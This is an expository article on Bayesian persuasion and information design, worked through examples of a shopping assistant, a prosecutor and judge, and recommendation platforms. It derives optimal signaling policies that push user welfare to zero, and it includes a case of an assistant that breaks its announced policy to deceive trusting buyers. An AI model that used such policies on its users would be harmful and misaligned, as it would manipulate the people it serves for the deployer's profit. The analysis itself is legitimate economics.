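# Bayesian persuasion and information design as models of AI influence on human decisions

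## What the model assumes about the sender and the person who decides

Bayesian persuasion is an economic model of how one party can influence another's decision by choosing what the other will learn. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) gave the model its name and standard form in *Bayesian Persuasion*, though they note that Aumann and Maschler had used very similar mathematics to study repeated games. The *sender* decides what information the *receiver* will get. The receiver updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and then does what is best for herself. The sender can gain even though the receiver knows he chose the information with his own interests in mind and interprets it correctly.

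Economists first applied the model to institutions. Kamenica's (2019) review of the field, *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, mentions schools that issue only coarse grades, planners who release partial information about the solvency of banks, and navigation services that give drivers noisy traffic reports. The sender can also be an AI system, such as a shopping assistant, a recommender, or a feed that ranks posts, or the company that deploys it. Many authors use the term *information design* instead of Bayesian persuasion. Kamenica treats the two as synonyms, but finds that "information design" is more common when the designer is a social planner or when several receivers interact.

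### A shopping assistant and its user

Suppose a user asks an assistant about a pair of running shoes. Whether the shoes suit her is the *state*. The assistant can tell from her past orders, her returns and what she wrote about her knees, but she knows only that shoes of this kind suit 40 percent of people like her. That 40 percent is the *prior*, and the model assumes that the sender (the assistant) and the receiver (the user) share it.

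Her possible *actions* are to buy or not to buy. After the price is subtracted, a suitable pair is worth 1 to her and an unsuitable pair is worth −1, while not buying is worth 0. She therefore buys whenever she thinks the chance of a good fit is above one half. At exactly one half she is indifferent, and by convention she does what the sender prefers, which is to buy. The company behind the assistant earns a commission of 1 on every sale, whether or not the shoes fit. Their interests conflict only because the company's payoff, unlike hers, does not depend on the state.

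The assistant can send one of two *messages*, "good match" or "weak match". Its *signaling policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each message in each state. Kamenica lists half a dozen other names for this object, among them "experiment", "information structure" and, confusingly, "signal", which in his usage means the whole rule and not the single message. Here is one such policy, with invented numbers, applied to 100 users:

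| | "Good match" | "Weak match" | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes suit | 36 (90%) | 4 (10%) | 40 |
| Shoes do not suit | 24 (40%) | 36 (60%) | 60 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

A user who reads "good match" works out her new belief, the *posterior*, with Bayes' rule. She divides the probability of a good fit together with this message by the total probability of the message:

P(suits | "good match") = (0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.36 / 0.60 = 0.6

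So she buys. After "weak match" the same calculation gives 0.04 / 0.40, or 10 percent, and she does not buy. Across the 100 users, the company collects 60 commissions. The users gain 36 from good purchases and lose 24 on bad ones, a net gain of 12. The policy in the table therefore leaves users better off than no information, which would lead to no sales and no gain for either side, but worse off than full information, which would lead to 40 sales and a gain of 40 for users.

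### The order of moves

Much depends on who does what when. In Kamenica's review the moves come in this order:

1. The sender chooses a signaling policy.
2. The receiver observes which policy the sender chose.
3. Chance draws the state, according to the prior.
4. Chance draws the message, with the probabilities that the policy sets for that state.
5. The receiver observes the message.
6. The receiver acts.

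The sender makes his only choice first, before the state is determined. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, single out this timing as what separates the model from older related models, in which an informed party picks a message after learning the state.

The shopping assistant looks at the user's data before it answers, which is consistent with the model's sequence. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) sets out the standard model with a sender who observes the state and then draws the message from the policy. The policy already binds him, so he can't change it after observing the state. The sender also doesn't have to observe the state himself. Bergemann and Morris give the example of a doctor who chooses a diagnostic test without knowing the patient's condition, even though the result has to depend on that condition.

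A harder case is a sender who already has the data when he writes the policy. Kamenica discusses a school that may know every student's ability before it decides how to grade. He argues that this is harmless if the student body is so large that everyone knows the overall distribution of ability. An assistant that serves millions of people under one policy seems to meet this condition. If it instead rewrote its policy for each user after reading her file, the condition would fail, because the choice of policy would reveal something about her.

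### Why posteriors average out to the prior

In the example, 60 users end with a belief of 60 percent and 40 users with a belief of 10 percent. The average is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40, which equals the prior. This would hold with other numbers too, because the probability of a message times the posterior after it is the share of all users who receive that message and whom the shoes suit: 36 in 100 for "good match" and 4 in 100 for "weak match". Adding these shares over all messages counts every user with a good fit once, and the messages don't change how many such users there are, so the sum is still 40 in 100.

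Kamenica and Gentzkow call a set of posteriors *Bayes plausible* when it passes this test. Outside economics, the same fact is called conservation of expected evidence. The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates it with a violation from the witch trials that the confessor Spee observed. If the accused woman fled, that counted as proof of her guilt, and if she stayed, that also counted as proof, because the devil was said to have detained her. But if one outcome raises the probability of guilt, the other must lower it, and the two changes must balance when each is weighted by its probability. In the shoe example, a 60 percent chance of moving up by 20 points balances a 40 percent chance of moving down by 30.

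Because the posteriors must average to the prior, no policy can make every user more optimistic, and any rise in confidence after "good match" must be offset by a fall after "weak match". This is the only limit that correct updating imposes. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that every set of posteriors that averages to the prior can be produced by some policy. In that policy, the probability of a message in a given state equals the posterior for that state after the message, times the overall probability of the message, divided by the prior for the state. For "good match" when the shoes suit, that is 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 0.9, the figure in the table. The sender can therefore choose directly among sets of posteriors instead of among policies, and concavification is the geometric method for finding his best choice.

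### Three strong assumptions

The model requires a receiver who applies Bayes' rule without error, starts from the right prior and takes the best action given the result. Kamenica calls her behavior "mechanical", which it must be for the sender to plan around it. Experiments can measure how closely real people fit this description.

She must also know the policy, because what she can infer from "good match" depends on how often the assistant says it of suitable shoes (90 percent) and unsuitable ones (40 percent). A user who believed that the assistant never praises an unsuitable shoe would be certain that the shoe suited her and would buy it. One who believed that it praises 80 percent of unsuitable shoes would compute 0.36 / 0.84, about 43 percent, and would not buy. In the standard model, given formally in *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment*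 (2026), the payoffs, the prior and the policy are all common knowledge and only the state is hidden, so the receiver has nothing to learn about the sender. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) drops the assumption that the policy is known and studies a receiver who has to infer it over many rounds, which is closer to how people get to know an app.

Finally, the model assumes *commitment*, which means that the sender neither misreports nor hides the message that the policy produces. This still allows messages that many people would call lies. In the table, the assistant says "good match" to 24 people whom the shoes do not suit. But under the policy "good match" means a 60 percent chance that the shoes suit the user, so a user who knows the policy is not deceived. Commitment does forbid changing the message after the policy has drawn it. Suppose the assistant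 announced the policy in the table and then said "good match" to everybody. Users who trusted the announcement would all buy. The company would collect 100 commissions instead of 60, and the users would go from a gain of 12 to a loss of 20. They would all believe that the chance of a good match was 60 percent when it was actually 40, so the averaging rule protects only a receiver who knows the policy in use.

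Kamenica and Gentzkow admit that the commitment assumption is strong and point to places where it roughly holds. Prosecutors must by law hand over evidence that favors the accused. Medical journals require researchers to register a trial before enrolling the first patient. A soft drink maker that runs a public taste test lets customers see both the test and the result. A deployed assistant may not belong on this list. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the sender gains at least as much under commitment as in any other communication game with the same payoffs and prior, so their results give an upper bound on the sender's gain even where commitment fails. This bound applies only to receivers who reason correctly about what the sender will do, so it does not cover the trusting users who bought 100 pairs of shoes.

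### Neighboring models

Without commitment, the sender's messages are *cheap talk*, meaning that they have no direct effect on payoffs, bind nobody and cannot be checked. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer who must place her in a demanding or an undemanding job. If Sally wants the job that fits her, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her, but if she wants the demanding job regardless, the employer learns nothing from what she says. The shoe company is in the second position, because if "good match" led to purchases, the assistant would say it of every pair. Users can foresee this, so they ignore the message, still put the chance of a good match at 40 percent, and buy nothing. Sales fall from 60 to zero, so the freedom to say anything hurts the company itself. *Strategic Information Transmission*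 (Sobel and Crawford, 1982), the founding paper, shows that when interests conflict only mildly, the sender still reports which of several ranges the truth lies in, but nothing more exact. Sally might like to pass for slightly abler than she is, but if the employer recognizes only a few broad grades of ability, claiming the next grade up may put her in a job she cannot handle, which gives her a reason to report her grade honestly.

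*Verifiable disclosure* lets the sender withhold information but not falsify it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples, who may put any true statement on the label. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. If it promises nothing, they assume the box is empty. The seller does best to disclose the exact count, provided buyers know that he knows it. An assistant that could prove a good fit, but could not fake the proof, would likewise end up with 40 sales and fully informed users. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, places cheap talk and verifiable disclosure at opposite ends of a scale of how much lying hurts the sender. In between, senders almost always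 exaggerate and receivers discount what they hear. Kamenica and Gentzkow connect disclosure to persuasion by showing that a sender who publicly chooses what to find out, learns the result in private and then decides which verifiable facts to release reaches the same outcomes as one with full commitment. Grossman's seller cannot do this because he already knows what is in the box.

*Mechanism design* changes rules such as prices, contracts and who gets what in an auction while holding information fixed, whereas information design changes who knows what while holding the rules fixed. The shoe company is doing mechanism design if it offers free returns, and information design if it rewrites the policy behind "good match". Real sellers do both at once. *Information Design and Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, Heumann and Morris, 2026) analyzes a seller who offers goods of varying quality and also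 controls how much buyers learn about their own tastes. A seller who controls only one of these may do best with full disclosure, or with a separate offer for every type of buyer. A seller who controls both always gains by withholding some information, so that buyers with different tastes receive the same signal and face the same offer.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the sender can influence the receiver only by changing what she believes, and cannot pay her or alter her payoffs in any other way. Kamenica reserves the word "persuasion" for this kind of influence, which he distinguishes from providing incentives and from making an action easier. In the shoe example, the user's gain of 1 from a good purchase and loss of 1 from a bad one are fixed, so the assistant can change her mind only by moving her belief across the threshold of one half. The model therefore excludes free returns, which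 reduce her loss from a bad purchase, and one-tap checkout, which makes buying easier. It also excludes an assistant that slowly gives her a taste for new shoes. If that assistant brought her to the point of buying at a 30 percent chance of a good fit, she would buy at the prior of 40 percent without any message.

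## The prosecutor and the judge: how the best signaling policy is found

In the shoe example, the company sold 60 pairs to 100 users, but it could have sold 80 with a better policy. Kamenica and Gentzkow show how to find the sender's best policy, starting with the example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict.

The prosecutor and the judge both start with a 0.3 probability that the defendant is guilty. The judge (the receiver) gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts if she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor (the sender) gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. His signaling policy is the investigation, which consists of whom he subpoenas, which forensic tests he orders, and what he asks an expert witness. He must report the result truthfully, but he may choose any investigation,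 including one that sometimes incriminates an innocent defendant but never clears a guilty one.

If he investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone, because guilt is less likely than innocence. If his investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts the 30 percent who are guilty. His best investigation always returns "guilty" for a guilty defendant and also returns "guilty" with probability 3/7 for an innocent one. For 100 defendants, that gives:

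| | "Guilty" | "Innocent" | All defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

After "guilty" the judge's posterior is 30/60, or 0.5, just enough to convict. After "innocent" it is zero. She therefore convicts 60 defendants out of 100, although she knows 70 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

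The judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's best policy. With no information, she acquits everyone and is right in 70 cases out of 100. Under the policy, she convicts all 30 guilty defendants but also 30 of the 70 innocent ones, so she is again right in 70 cases. Full disclosure would make her right every time. In their 2009 working paper, Kamenica and Gentzkow note that no policy can make a receiver worse off on average than she would be with no information. They conclude that if persuasion systematically harms real audiences, those audiences may not be fully rational. However, the model gives the defendants no payoff, and the judge's payoff treats acquitting 30 guilty people as exactly as bad as convicting 30 innocent ones.

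The prosecutor has no reason to reopen the investigation once he sees the result. After "innocent" the judge is certain, and no further test will change her mind. After "guilty" she is about to convict, so another test could only lose him the conviction. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that under any optimal policy, the persuader has nothing to gain from further tests, whatever the result.

### Choosing beliefs instead of policies

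The general method starts by working out what the receiver would do at each possible belief μ (here, the probability of guilt) and the sender's resulting expected payoff, v̂(μ). In the courtroom, v̂ is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upward. Kamenica points out that if the sender also cares about the state, the belief enters v̂ twice. It determines the receiver's action, and it gives the probabilities for computing what that action is worth to the sender. The same belief can be used for both because a Bayesian receiver is well calibrated, so half of the defendants whom the judge thinks 50 percent likely to be guilty are in fact guilty.

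The sender then chooses a set of posteriors that averages to the prior, with a probability for each. The rule used for the shoes, written in symbols, gives the policy that produces them:

π(s | ω) = μₛ(ω) × τ(s) / μ₀(ω)

Here π(s | ω) is the probability of message s in state ω, μₛ is the posterior after s, τ(s) is the overall probability of s, and μ₀ is the prior. For a given state, the sum of the right-hand side over all messages is the average posterior divided by the prior. This ratio is 1, so these are valid probabilities. Applying Bayes' rule to them gives back the posteriors μₛ.

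Suppose the prosecutor wants posteriors of 0 and 0.5. They average to 0.3 only if 0.5 occurs with probability 0.6. The formula then gives "guilty" a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1 for guilty defendants and 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7 for innocent ones, which are the numbers in the table.

Allowing more messages does not make the problem harder. If an investigation could end in a hundred different reports, the prosecutor could replace every report that leads to a conviction with the single word "convict", and every other report with "acquit". The judge would still comply, because her belief after "convict" is an average of beliefs at which she would have convicted. Every policy is therefore equivalent to one whose messages are *recommended actions* that the receiver is willing to follow. Kamenica and Gentzkow compare this to the revelation principle, a similar simplification in mechanism design.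 They add in their working paper that the sender never needs to induce more actions than there are states. In this model, a shopping assistant advising someone on a purchase needs only two messages, "buy" and "don't buy", however many ways it could phrase its advice.

### The graph

The graph of v̂ plots the prosecutor's payoff on the vertical axis against the judge's belief on the horizontal axis. The payoff is 0 until the belief reaches 0.5, where it jumps to 1 and stays there. For any two posteriors, one on each side of the prior, we can draw a straight line between their points on the graph. The height of this line at the prior is the prosecutor's expected payoff, because the weights that average the posteriors to 0.3 also average the payoffs.

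Full disclosure corresponds to the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which has a height of 0.3 at the prior. Silence corresponds to the graph itself, which has a height of 0 there. The highest possible line runs from (0, 0) to the corner at (0.5, 1) and has a height of 0.6 at the prior.

If we repeat this for every prior, the best heights trace out the *concave closure* V, the smallest concave function that lies on or above v̂. It has the shape of a string pulled tight over the graph of v̂. Formally, V(μ) is the largest z such that (μ, z) is in the convex hull of the graph, which is the set of all weighted averages of points on the graph. In the courtroom, V equals 2μ up to a belief of 0.5 and equals 1 from there on. The sender's best payoff is V(μ₀), and he gains from persuasion exactly when V(μ₀) is greater than v̂(μ₀). Economists call this procedure *concavification*. It works no matter whose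 payoff v̂ represents, so a planner can also use it to find the policy that is best for society.

With other payoffs, the best policy can be quite different. In an example from the working paper, a university designs a midterm review for an assistant professor. Her ability is 1 or 2, neither side knows which, and the quality of her research is her ability times her effort. If she thinks the chance of high ability is below 3/8, she considers tenure out of reach and makes no effort. At 3/8 her effort jumps to 0.75, and it rises further once her belief passes 3/4. The university wants to maximize the average quality of research. If the prior is below 3/8, the best review reveals to some professors that their ability is low and leaves the others believing their chance of high ability is exactly 3/8. If the prior is above 3/8, it reveals to some that their ability is high and again leaves the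 others at 3/8. With a prior of 0.6, silence and full disclosure both yield an average quality of 1.2, while the best review yields 1.38.

### When silence or full disclosure is best

If v̂ is concave, every line segment between two points on its graph lies on or below the graph, so revealing nothing is an optimal policy for the sender. If v̂ is convex, every such segment lies on or above the graph, and full disclosure is optimal because it spreads the posteriors as far apart as possible.

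Two extreme cases show where these shapes come from. If the sender has the same payoff as the receiver, v̂ is convex, because the payoff from each action is a straight line in the belief and the receiver always picks the action with the highest line. He therefore discloses everything. If his payoff is the exact opposite of hers, the graph is upside down, and he can never gain from telling her anything. In between, if she sets her action equal to the expected state and he simply wants a high action, v̂ is a straight line and his average payoff is the same under every policy.

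Most graphs are neither convex nor concave. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that in these cases persuasion can benefit the sender only if there is *information the sender would share*, meaning a belief that, if he held it privately, he would rather pass on to the receiver than let her act on the prior. This condition is also sufficient if the receiver strictly prefers her default action at the prior, so that a small change in her belief doesn't change what she does. The courtroom example meets both conditions. The judge already acquits at 0.3, so the prosecutor loses nothing by lowering the probability of guilt to zero for some defendants, which lets him raise it to 0.5 for others. If the receiver has a finite number of actions, she strictly prefers one of them at almost every prior. A seller can therefore nearly always gain from persuasion when a customer wouldn't buy at the prior but would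 at some other belief.

All these tests require v̂, which one can compute only after working out how the receiver will respond. *On the Optimality of Full Disclosure* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for full disclosure that is stated directly in terms of the sender's and receiver's payoffs. This condition is weaker than those in earlier work, so it covers more cases.

### Two properties of an optimal policy

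Under the optimal policy, the judge never acquits a guilty defendant. If the investigation sometimes returned "innocent" for guilty people, the prosecutor could switch those results to "guilty", which would add convictions and make "guilty" more convincing. In general, if the sender ranks an action last in every state, an optimal policy leads the receiver to take it only when she is certain that it is right for her.

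When the judge convicts, she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. If her belief after "guilty" were above 0.5, the prosecutor could send that message for a few more innocent defendants and she would still convict. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that with finitely many actions, apart from some coincidental payoffs, the receiver is indifferent in this way whenever an optimal policy leaves her uncertain about every state.

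The policy in the shoe example has neither property. The assistant says "weak match" to 4 users whom the shoes would suit, and the 60 users who read "good match" are 60 percent confident when 50 percent would be enough for them to buy. If the assistant says "good match" to those 4 users as well, sales rise from 60 to 64. It can then say "good match" to another 16 users whom the shoes don't suit, which lowers the confidence of everyone who reads "good match" to exactly 50 percent. The company sells 80 pairs, 40 that suit the buyer and 40 that don't, and the users' net gain drops from 12 to zero.

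Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same pattern for a product whose value to the buyer can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The best product trial leaves some customers sure that the product isn't for them and the rest just willing to buy. Similarly, a car salesman who tells some customers not to buy gains credibility with the others, and ideally he recommends the car to as many people as that credibility allows. The firm gets the whole benefit of the trade.

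An outcome this bad for the judge depends on the prosecutor knowing her exact threshold. If the judge has private evidence, or the prosecutor is unsure how strict she is, v̂ becomes a smooth curve instead of a step, and the indifference result no longer holds. A judge whose belief is exactly 0.5 would also benefit from even a little more evidence of her own.

### A stricter judge

For a sender who always wants the same one of two actions, the solution reduces to a short formula. Let p be the prior, t the belief at which the receiver acts as he wishes, and q the probability that she does so. When she acts, her average belief is at least t, and when she doesn't, it is at least 0. Since her beliefs must average to the prior, p is at least q × t, so q can be at most p/t. The sender reaches this limit by making her belief exactly t when she acts and 0 when she doesn't. Because no probability can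 exceed 1, his best result is

q = min(1, p/t)

For the original judge this gives 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and for the shoes 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. A judge who convicts only when his belief in guilt is at least 0.75 convicts 40 percent of the time. The next table shows the results for 100 defendants when the prosecutor adapts his policy to the judge. He needs no evidence to persuade the most lenient judge.

| The judge convicts at | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
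|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 10 | 90 |
| 1 | 30 | 0 | 100 |

The stricter judge learns more because the prosecutor must produce better evidence to convince her. By her own standards, though, she still gains nothing. Her threshold of 0.75 means she considers a wrongful conviction three times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so the 10 wrongful convictions she makes with the evidence are exactly as bad as the 30 wrongful acquittals she would have made without it.

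A judge who minds both errors equally would gain if she could bind herself to the stricter standard. She would be right in 90 cases instead of 70, but she would have to acquit a defendant she thought 60 percent likely to be guilty. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that if the receiver can commit as fully as the sender, and there is an action the sender likes least, full disclosure is always a possible equilibrium, because the receiver can threaten to take that action unless she is certain.

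### Closer preferences can mean less information

From the bottom row of the table to the top, the judge's preferences move closer to the prosecutor's, his payoff rises, and the share of correct verdicts falls. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that with commitment, closer preferences can lead the sender to reveal either more or less information, whereas in models of cheap talk they usually lead him to reveal more. A sender gains more from informing a receiver who will use the information as he would like, but he also needs to reveal less to get her to do what he wants.

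In another of their examples, a lobbyist can pay for a study to influence a politician, who will choose the policy that the evidence suggests is best for society. The lobbyist's ideal policy is αω + (1 − α)ω*, where ω is the socially best policy, ω* is a fixed policy that his employer favors, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how far his ideal moves with the facts. His payoff is (2α − 1) times the square of the politician's expectation of ω, plus terms that no study can change on average. Since ω* appears only in those terms, his choice of study depends on α and not on which policy his employer favors. He commissions a study that reveals everything if α is above one half, because his payoff is then convex in the politician's expectation, and commissions none if α is below one half, because it is then concave.

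The politician's average policy is the same under any study, so the lobbyist's wish to push it upward doesn't affect his choice of study, however extreme ω* is. In Sobel and Crawford's cheap-talk model, by contrast, such a wish destroys communication. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that in that model's main example, no communication is possible once the sender's ideal action differs from the receiver's by more than a quarter of the whole range, whereas with commitment the sender discloses everything however large the gap. The lobbying example also never produces a slanted study. If industries do fund slanted studies, Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest in the published article that the industries' audience may not be fully rational, that the industries can tamper with the results, or that their payoffs differ from those in the example.

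Curello and Sinander (2022), in *The comparative statics of persuasion*, ask more generally which changes in the sender's payoff lead him to reveal more. They study payoffs that depend only on the average of the receiver's belief. Their condition is roughly that whenever the straight line between two points on the old graph of v̂ lies on or above that graph, the line between the same two beliefs on the new graph must lie on or above the new graph. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient to ensure that, for every prior, the sender doesn't switch to a strictly less informative policy. With two states, it also guarantees that any change in policy is toward more information. With more states, that guarantee requires a further condition on the old graph, which they describe as demanding. Closer interests can lead to more disclosure when they change the graph in this way, and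 the paper gives a simple test for when they do.

### Where the geometry came from

Aumann and Maschler developed concavification during the Cold War. From 1966 to 1968, they and Richard Stearns were among the economists who advised the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. According to Kamenica, one of their concerns was that American negotiators might reveal the nature of the country's arsenal by how they bargained. In their model, two players repeatedly play one of two games, and only one player knows which game it is. If he acts on that knowledge, his moves reveal it to the other player.

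*Games with incomplete information* (Forges, 2019) illustrates this with an example in which both games are equally likely. If the informed player ignores what he knows, he gets 0. If he plays only once, he can use his knowledge fully and get 1. If the game goes on forever, the best long-run average he can guarantee is one half, which is the height of the concave closure. The players care only about this average, so his early moves don't affect his payoff and can serve as messages.

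Kamenica and Gentzkow describe this problem as mathematically analogous to theirs. Forges agrees only for its first part. The informed player in the repeated game already knows the state and cannot commit to a policy. The hard part of the proof is to show that his opponent can keep his payoff from exceeding the concave closure. Bayesian persuasion has no such step, since the receiver simply responds to what she learns. Kamenica and Gentzkow also claim that Nash equilibrium, the solution concept in the older work, allows for commitment, which Forges considers "disputable".

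Rayo and Segal studied a closely related problem in *Optimal Information Disclosure* (2010), working at the same time as Kamenica and Gentzkow. Their sender offers a "prospect" that has some profitability to him and some relevance to the receiver. She sees only his signal and accepts if the expected relevance exceeds what her time or money is worth elsewhere. One example of a sender in their 2009 draft is an internet advertising platform, whose prospects are ads. The sender typically does best by giving the same signal for relevant but less profitable prospects ("baits") and less relevant but more profitable ones ("switches").

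Suppose, with invented numbers, that users click on an ad if its expected relevance is at least 0.5. One ad has relevance 0.8 and earns the platform 1 per click, another has relevance 0.3 and earns 4, and the two come up equally often. If the platform labels them honestly, users click only on the first, and the platform earns an average of 0.5 per ad shown. If it gives both the same label, their average relevance is 0.55, so users click on both and the platform earns an average of 2.5. The more relevant ad raises the average enough that users also click on the less relevant one, just as including the 30 guilty defendants among the "guilty" results leads the judge to convict 30 innocent people too.

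### Why the graph fails with many states

With two states, one number describes the receiver's belief, so v̂ can be drawn as a two-dimensional graph. With three states, the belief is a point in a triangle and v̂ is a surface above it. With more than three, v̂ can't be drawn, and a platform that chooses among a thousand products faces far more than three states. The general results still hold, but one can no longer read the solution off a graph.

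Kamenica and Gentzkow show that if the sender's payoff depends only on the expected value of the state, plotting the payoff against that expectation reveals whether the sender can benefit from persuasion, but can greatly overstate how much. In their example the state is −1, 0 or 1, the receiver's action equals her expectation, and the sender gets the square of her action. The concave closure of the plot has a height of 1 everywhere, which suggests that the sender can always get 1. But if the state is 0 with probability 0.9 and −1 or 1 with probability 0.05 each, even his best policy, full disclosure, gets him only 0.1. The closure's height at an expectation of 0 comes from an even mixture of −1 and 1, but the state is usually 0.

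If someone can list all the states and actions, linear programming replaces the graph, with the probabilities of each recommendation in each state as the unknowns. Kamenica reports Dughmi and Xu's finding that computing the sender's best payoff is extremely hard in general. However, fast methods exist if the actions are statistically alike, or if a nearly optimal policy is good enough and the receiver will accept advice slightly worse than her best option.

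## A recommendation platform that wants its users to buy

Suppose an online shop shows each user one product at a time and either recommends it or doesn't. As in the shoe example, only the shop's software can measure how good the product is, and every purchase earns the same commission. There are now three grades of quality instead of two, so we find the shop's best policy with a linear program instead of the graph, which takes a few lines of arithmetic.

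### The program and its constraints

A policy can always consist of recommended actions, so the unknowns are the probabilities π(a | ω) that the platform recommends action a in state ω. Let u(a, ω) be the platform's payoff and v(a, ω) the user's. The platform maximizes

Σ (over ω and a) μ₀(ω) π(a | ω) u(a, ω)

subject to these constraints:

- Σ (over ω) μ₀(ω) π(a | ω) [v(a, ω) − v(a′, ω)] ≥ 0, for every action a and every alternative a′
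- Σ (over a) π(a | ω) = 1, for every state ω
- π(a | ω) ≥ 0, for every a and ω

The platform maximizes its average payoff, assuming users do what it recommends. The top line is the *obedience constraint*, which ensures that they do. It compares a with a′ from the viewpoint of a user who has just read "do a" and updated her belief. Bayes' rule would divide every term by the total probability of that message. Multiplying by this probability removes the division without changing the sign, and makes the constraint linear in the unknowns. The other two lines require the π(a | ω) to be probabilities. Bayes plausibility needs no separate constraint, because every policy satisfies it.

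### Three grades of quality

Let 20 percent of products be good, 30 percent middling and 50 percent bad. Buying a good product is worth 1 to the user, a middling one −0.5 and a bad one −2. Someone who buys blindly loses 0.95 on average, so without a message she buys nothing. If g, m and b are the shares of good, middling and bad products that the platform recommends, it maximizes its sales,

0.2g + 0.3m + 0.5b,

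subject to the obedience constraint for "buy":

0.2g − 0.15m − 1.0b ≥ 0

The obedience constraint for "don't buy" holds automatically. The user's gains from buying the recommended and the unrecommended products add up to −0.95, and the recommended ones contribute at least zero, so she would lose money by buying an unrecommended product.

Only good products make a recommendation worth following. If the platform recommends all of them, users gain 0.2 per product shown, and the platform can spend this trust on products that users would rather not have. A middling sale uses up 0.5 of it and a bad sale 2, so the same trust pays for four times as many middling sales as bad ones. The platform therefore recommends every middling product first, at a cost of 0.15. The remaining 0.05 covers 5 percent of the bad products. For 1,000 products, this gives:

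| Quality | Products | Recommended and sold | Users' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 200 | 200 | +200 |
| Middling | 300 | 300 | −150 |
| Bad | 500 | 25 | −50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 525 | 0 |

Users buy 52.5 percent of the time and gain nothing on average, compared with 0.2 under full disclosure. They would refuse about 62 percent of these purchases if they knew the quality.

The order in which the platform uses up trust greatly affects its sales. If it used it all on bad products, it would sell 300 items instead of 525. If its software could only tell good products from the rest, it would have to recommend middling and bad ones at the same rate, about 17 percent, and would sell 339. Better data on quality is therefore very valuable to this platform, but users get none of the benefit.

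*No-regret Bayesian Recommendation to Homogeneous Users* (Feng, Tang and Xu, 2022) describes the solution as a fractional knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag of limited capacity with the items that give the most value for their weight and cuts the last item to fit. The best policy has a threshold state. The platform recommends everything users like better than the threshold, nothing they like less, and some fraction of the products at the threshold, which here are the bad ones. If commissions differ, the platform ranks products by commission per unit of harm to the user. If a bad product paid 5 and the others 1, a bad sale would earn 2.5 per unit of harm and a middling sale only 2, so the platform would recommend 20 percent of the bad products and no middling ones.

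### Choosing among many products

A platform usually also decides which product to steer people toward. Dughmi and Xu (2015), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, give the example of a financial adviser and two stocks. Each stock is equally likely to be low, moderate or high, with short-term returns of 0, slightly more than 1, and 2. In the long run, a moderate stock returns 1 and the others return nothing. The investor cares about the short term and the adviser about the long term. Under full disclosure, the investor takes a high stock whenever there is one, and so gets a moderate stock in only 3 of the 9 equally likely combinations. The adviser does better by recommending the moderate stock when there is exactly one and tossing a coin otherwise. The investor then gets a moderate stock in 5 of the 9 cases. He follows the recommendation because the recommended stock's expected short-term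 return is slightly higher than the other's.

Two stocks with three possible grades each make nine states. Ten products make 59,049 states and twenty make about 3.5 billion, and the linear program needs a variable for every pair of state and action. The distribution of the products' qualities determines how much of this computation a platform can avoid. If the qualities are independent and identically distributed, Dughmi and Xu find the exact optimum in time that grows polynomially with the number of products, by treating the products like bidders in a single-item auction. A simpler policy that draws a separate message about each product achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best payoff.

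If the products are independent but have different distributions, computing the platform's best expected payoff is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult puzzle. Dughmi and Xu leave open whether the platform could still efficiently draw the right recommendation in each case without calculating what the whole policy earns. They also give a method for any distribution from which the platform can sample, which solves the linear program on the sample alone. The resulting policy earns slightly less than the best possible payoff, and a user could sometimes do slightly better by disobeying its recommendations. They prove that no method relying only on samples can avoid shortcomings of this kind.

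### Why public messages are harder

A "best seller" badge that every visitor sees is a public message, whereas a personal feed sends private ones. Dughmi and Xu (2016) compare the two in *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities*, where many users each choose between two actions and don't care what the others do.

A small invented example shows how a platform can sell less with a public message than with private ones. A jacket is equally likely to be warm or light. Ann gains 1 from a warm jacket and loses 2 on a light one, and Ben has the opposite tastes. Neither buys without information. With private messages, the platform can tell Ann to buy whenever the jacket is warm and half the time when it is light, so she buys 75 percent of the time. It does the reverse for Ben and expects 1.5 sales in total. A public message gives Ann and Ben the same belief about the jacket. Ann buys only if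 the chance that it is warm is at least two thirds, and Ben only if that chance is at most one third, so the platform never sells more than one jacket.

If the platform sends thousands of users the same message, it has to find beliefs at which as many as possible are willing to buy at once, and choosing which users to persuade together is a combinatorial problem. Dughmi and Xu prove, by a reduction from graph coloring, that even getting within a constant factor of the best public policy is NP-hard (no fast method exists unless a very widely held conjecture is false). This holds even when the platform's payoff is a simple sum over users. Private messages raise the platform's payoff and are also much easier to optimize, because with such a sum the platform can solve a separate small problem for each user.

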